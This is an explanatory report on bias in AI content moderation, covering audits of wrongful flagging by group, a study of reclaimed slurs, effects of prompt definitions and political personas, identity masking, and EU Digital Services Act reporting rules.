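A group can have a high value for reasons other than its name. In the three datasets of longer texts (film plots, television summaries and a moderation test set from OpenAI), Anthropic's model wrongly flagged about 25% of acceptable texts about men, compared with 8% of all acceptable texts. But the texts about men may contain more fights, and violence was the most common theme among the wrongly flagged texts in these datasets. Template phrases such as "hug gay" provide a cleaner test, because only the identity term varies. OpenAI's service never wrongly flagged a template phrase about men, but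 it wrongly flagged LGBT phrases at 3.59 times the overall rate.

The ratio also doesn't show how many acceptable posts a service suppresses. A service that removed all of them would get a perfect 1.0. In the three datasets of longer texts, OpenAI's ratio for men was 5.05, but its overall false-positive rate was only 3%, so it wrongly flagged about 15% of the texts about men. In the comment data, Meta's Llama Guard had a lower ratio of 2.33 for white people but an overall rate of 20%, so it wrongly flagged about 47% of the comments about them.

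### The same attack on different targets

Fasching and Lelkes built 958,500 hateful sentences from templates, varying the target by inserting the names of 125 groups into the same insults and calls for harm. They added 378,750 positive and neutral sentences as controls. Seven systems scored the sentences from 0 to 1: Perspective API, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

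Moderation services scored identical insults very differently. Averaged across all groups, Mistral's moderation service scored the hateful sentences 0.94 and Perspective API scored them 0.51. Scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.94 for insults aimed at "woke people" and from 0.59 to 0.97 for those aimed at Christians. Switching suppliers can therefore change which attacks a platform removes, even if its rules stay the same.

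Scores also varied widely by target. Attacks based on sexual orientation averaged 0.82 and those based on race 0.79, compared with 0.58 for social class and 0.56 for education. These gaps may not be bias, because many platforms' rules protect race and sexual orientation but not education, and a system that follows such rules should score the attacks differently. Differences between systems are harder to defend, because the systems were scoring the same sentence about the same target.

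The same score can also lead to different decisions because thresholds vary. OpenAI's moderation service appeared to flag anything above 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scored 0.5 on both. The general models' thresholds varied by group, so two groups with equal average scores could still receive unequal protection.

The controls included sentences that praised a group but used a slur for it. When the slur was racial, mostly for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Either could be right, because such a sentence is probably offensive from a stranger but may be affectionate from a member of the group. None of the systems had information about the speaker.

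### An audit of reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is a word that people have used to degrade a group and that some of its members now use among themselves with pride or affection. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether moderation systems can recognise this use, partly because Perspective API is closing. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stop on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Researchers have also relied on the service as a measuring instrument, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, draw lessons from its loss.

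Chance and Chang say that platforms are switching to language models for moderation, and that these models often receive the moderation rules as text. They tested four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and a model they call WildChat), four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), and Perspective API for comparison. All date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

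The 300 posts came from a dataset that Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) describe in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. A third contained the n-word, a third an f-word that is a slur for gay men, and a third the b-word, an insult for women. Twenty-one people from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities labelled the posts, with at least six people for each slur. Chance and Chang classed each post as reclaimed or derogatory by majority vote.

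They measured agreement between each system and this majority with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the annotators and a model each label 60% of posts as reclaimed. They would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of posts by chance. If they agree on 64%, kappa is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.25. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for less agreement than chance.

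Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs and was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system, and the best result was 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, although it was designed to check requests to chatbots, not posts. As a group, the systems built for moderation did no better than the general models. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a system that labelled every post reclaimed would have had that same accuracy. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, after receiving extra definitions.

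These figures partly reflect the labels. The annotators had been asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the models' first prompt included no information about the author. When the annotators were asked to assume nothing about the author, 58.5% of their answers classed the slur as derogatory. The systems may therefore have disagreed with the majority because they were answering a different question. Chance and Chang also treated every post that was not reclaimed as derogatory, even if it was not hostile, such as one that used the b-word for an actual dog. This further complicates the comparison.

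The annotators also disagreed with each other. The table below gives their agreement on whether a slur was reclaimed as Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa for more than two people. The last two columns give the average gap between Perspective API's score for identity attacks and the share of annotators who would report the post as hate speech.

| Slur | Agreement among annotators | Gap if the author belongs to the group | Gap if the author is an outsider |
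|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. The kappa values alone are weak support for this, because no system could agree reliably with a majority label when the annotators agreed no more than expected by chance. The gaps between the systems' scores and what annotators wanted are better evidence. Perspective API's scores for posts with the n-word were close to what annotators wanted for outsiders but far from what they wanted for Black authors, and none was below 0.40. Chance and Chang also found that LlamaGuard 3 flagged posts with reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates. A Black author who uses the n-word affectionately therefore seems to face a higher risk of wrongful removal, although 100 posts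 are too few to say how much higher.

### Adding definitions to the prompt

A platform can rewrite a prompt much faster than it can retrain a model, so Chance and Chang tested whether better instructions would help. Their second prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the general models to assume the author belonged to the community.

Gemma 2 corrected more errors than it introduced for all three slurs, and GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation also improved. Llama 3 and WildChat generally changed more answers for the worse than for the better. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard could not adapt to the prompt because their rules are fixed in training. The prompt added both definitions and an assumption about the author, so the study can't show which produced the improvements.

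The definitions changed the models' explanations. Words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", became prominent and replaced more specific remarks about emojis or playful tone. The models even used "reclamatory", also from the prompt, when explaining why a post was derogatory. A moderator reading these explanations might think the model had applied the definition carefully when it had mostly repeated it.

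The researchers added a sentence to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but calling every post reclaimed would have scored about 0.74. The added sentence lowered the estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. ShieldGemma became more lenient, with little improvement in telling the two uses apart.

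### Silencing a group or leaving it exposed

Moderating a slur more leniently protects members of the targeted group who reclaim it, but leaves other members more exposed to abuse.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 posts containing a slur, of which 600 use it in a reclaimed sense and 400 use it as an attack. Its system gives each post a score from 0 to 1 and removes those above a threshold.

| Threshold for removal | Reclaimed posts wrongly removed | Attacks wrongly left up | All errors |
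|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 40 | 340 |
| 0.7 | 150 | 120 | 270 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 280 | 310 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 keeps up 270 more reclaimed posts but also leaves up 240 more attacks. The middle threshold produces the fewest errors, which is a good reason to choose it only if the two kinds of error are equally harmful. If leaving up an attack is three times as bad as removing a reclaimed post, the lowest threshold is best.

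An audit needs to measure both wrongful flags and missed abuse. Proebsting and colleagues deliberately measured only wrongful flags, so a service could improve its score by ignoring abuse. If an audit counted only missed abuse, a service could likewise improve its score by flagging more posts. A platform can reduce both errors only with better evidence about what a post means, such as the conversation around it.

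### Masking the group and hiding the author

Anonymising a post can mean masking the groups it names or hiding its author. Either can remove evidence that a moderator needs.

Garg and colleagues tested masking group names, a method they called "blindness". They replaced 35 words such as "gay" and "Asian" with a single marker that indicated an identity was present but not which one. Swapping one masked word for another therefore cannot change the score. They reported no significant loss of accuracy, so masking can work well for posts that merely mention a group.

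Masking identity terms works less well for attacks. "Of course the Norwegian guy is good with money" is a puzzling compliment, but with "Jewish" in place of "Norwegian" the remark draws on an old stereotype. Masking makes the two posts identical. If a platform masked every kind of group, "Keep Sikhs out of our schools" would also look the same as "Keep salesmen out of our schools". Masking can also fail to hide the group, because other words can still reveal it. Garg and colleagues give the example of Christians who go to church and Jews who go to temple.

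Employers have to remove names from applications, but automated moderation systems normally receive only the text of a post, without the author's name. The labels in the reclaimed-slur dataset show that this missing information can matter. Annotators were more willing to report the same post when they supposed that an outsider had written it, except in the case of the b-word. Chance and colleagues found that the author's assumed identity mattered most when the slur expressed pride and made little difference when the post was clearly derogatory.

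Many accounts give no reliable information about identity, and guessing it is risky, so platforms should not necessarily try to find out who their users are. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026), Tedeschini and Fasulo used a language model to guess from Italian and Spanish tweets and user profiles whether each user belonged to or supported the LGBTQ+ community. They then trained a second model on the guesses to help detect reclaimed slurs. The resulting system did no better than a simpler one. Its F1 scores were 0.88 against 0.90 in Italian and 0.64 against 0.67 in Spanish, and neither difference was statistically significant.

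The explicit guess about identity added nothing, but the simpler system also received the profiles, so this result does not show that knowing about the author is useless. The guesses were also a rough guide to meaning, since the model classed about 40% of the Italian authors as connected with the community, but only 19% of the Italian tweets used a term in a reclaimed way. Tedeschini and Fasulo themselves warn about privacy, consent, stereotyping and misclassification. A leaked list of users whom a platform believes to be gay could put them in danger, and EU data protection law restricts processing data about sexual orientation, ethnic origin and political opinions.

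Identity is also easy to fake. If accounts with a rainbow flag in their profile could use a slur freely, abusers would add the flag. Even knowing a user's true identity would not be enough to tell whether their use of a slur is abusive, because members of a group can use a slur to attack each other.

Moderators can use safer kinds of evidence, such as whether the post replies to a friend, quotes a song or follows a series of hostile messages. The post's author can also explain the context in an appeal and choose whether to disclose their identity. Chance and Chang suggest automating only the decisions that don't depend on who is speaking and sending the rest to human reviewers. Given how often the annotators disagreed, those reviewers would also need rules written with the affected communities, and some decisions would still be disputed.

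### Political viewpoint

Political views matter more in moderation than in hiring law. Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not political views, although some US states and the District of Columbia protect political affiliation or activity to some extent. Political views are often the subject of a post, and a system that removes one side's arguments more readily can affect public debate. Redacting those views would not help, because it would remove the content of the post.

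Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested how far political views can influence a model's decisions. The study has since appeared in a journal, according to the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026). The researchers told six open models to adopt characters from a collection of 200,000 and had them take a political questionnaire in each role. They kept the most extreme characters for each model, then asked the model to identify hateful posts and memes in each of those roles.

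Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points in the text models, but the models flagged different posts. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 36.7% of texts hateful when playing left-wing libertarians and 31.5% when playing right-wing authoritarians. As a left-wing libertarian, it caught more of the real hate speech, but slightly more of its flags were wrong.

The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled hateful towards political groups. Llama 3.1 70B's judgements favoured the models' own political side.

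| Target of the hateful posts | Flagged when playing left-wing characters | Flagged when playing right-wing characters |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B flagged more posts about every target when playing left-wing characters, so it became stricter without favouring either political side.

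The study shows that instructions can make a model partisan, but not that models are partisan without them. A platform is unlikely to tell its moderation system to play an extremist, and the more realistic danger is that a long policy prompt or a customer's instructions bias its decisions in ways the accuracy figure doesn't reflect. The effect also seems to depend on the model. An earlier paper from the same group, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), found little effect for hateful images and text together. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, found that models with more safety training were harder to influence through political characters and were more accurate (69.0% against 64.1%).

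A counterfactual audit suits this problem. "Democrats are ruining this city" and "Republicans are ruining this city" should get the same decision under almost any neutral policy, so an auditor can swap the parties without judging which group is more vulnerable. Comparing removal rates for left-wing and right-wing users is less informative, because one side may break the rules more often. Civelli and colleagues needed posts that human annotators had already labelled to tell that their models were making different errors.

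### What EU law requires platforms to report

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires all but the smallest online platforms to publish a moderation report at least once a year. If a platform uses automated moderation, its report must give indicators of the system's accuracy and possible rate of error, and describe any safeguards. Platforms must also state how many complaints they received about their decisions and how many decisions they reversed. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language.

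The Act does not require a breakdown of error rates by the author's or target's group. Suppose a system makes a million decisions and gets 20,000 wrong, an error rate of 2%. If 5,000 of the decisions concern reclaimed slurs and half of those are wrong, correcting all 2,500 errors would lower the published rate only to 1.75%. The breakdown by language would show whether the system works worse in Maltese than in German, but not separate AAVE from other English. The Act also doesn't specify whether the error rate should count permitted posts that the platform removed, abusive posts that it missed, or both.

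Reversed decisions are an imperfect substitute for a false-positive rate, because many people never complain. But complaints can supply some of the missing context. An author can explain that a slur was reclaimed, and a target can explain why a remark that looked harmless was an attack. A platform generally has to tell authors why it restricted their post and whether it used automation. They can challenge the decision free of charge, and so can someone who reported a post that the platform left up. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so the platform cannot leave it to software alone.

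The largest platforms must also assess each year whether their services endanger fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and non-discrimination. Separate error rates for reclaimed slurs and for attacks on particular groups would be useful evidence. A platform could estimate these rates from a labelled sample of posts without recording every user's identity.
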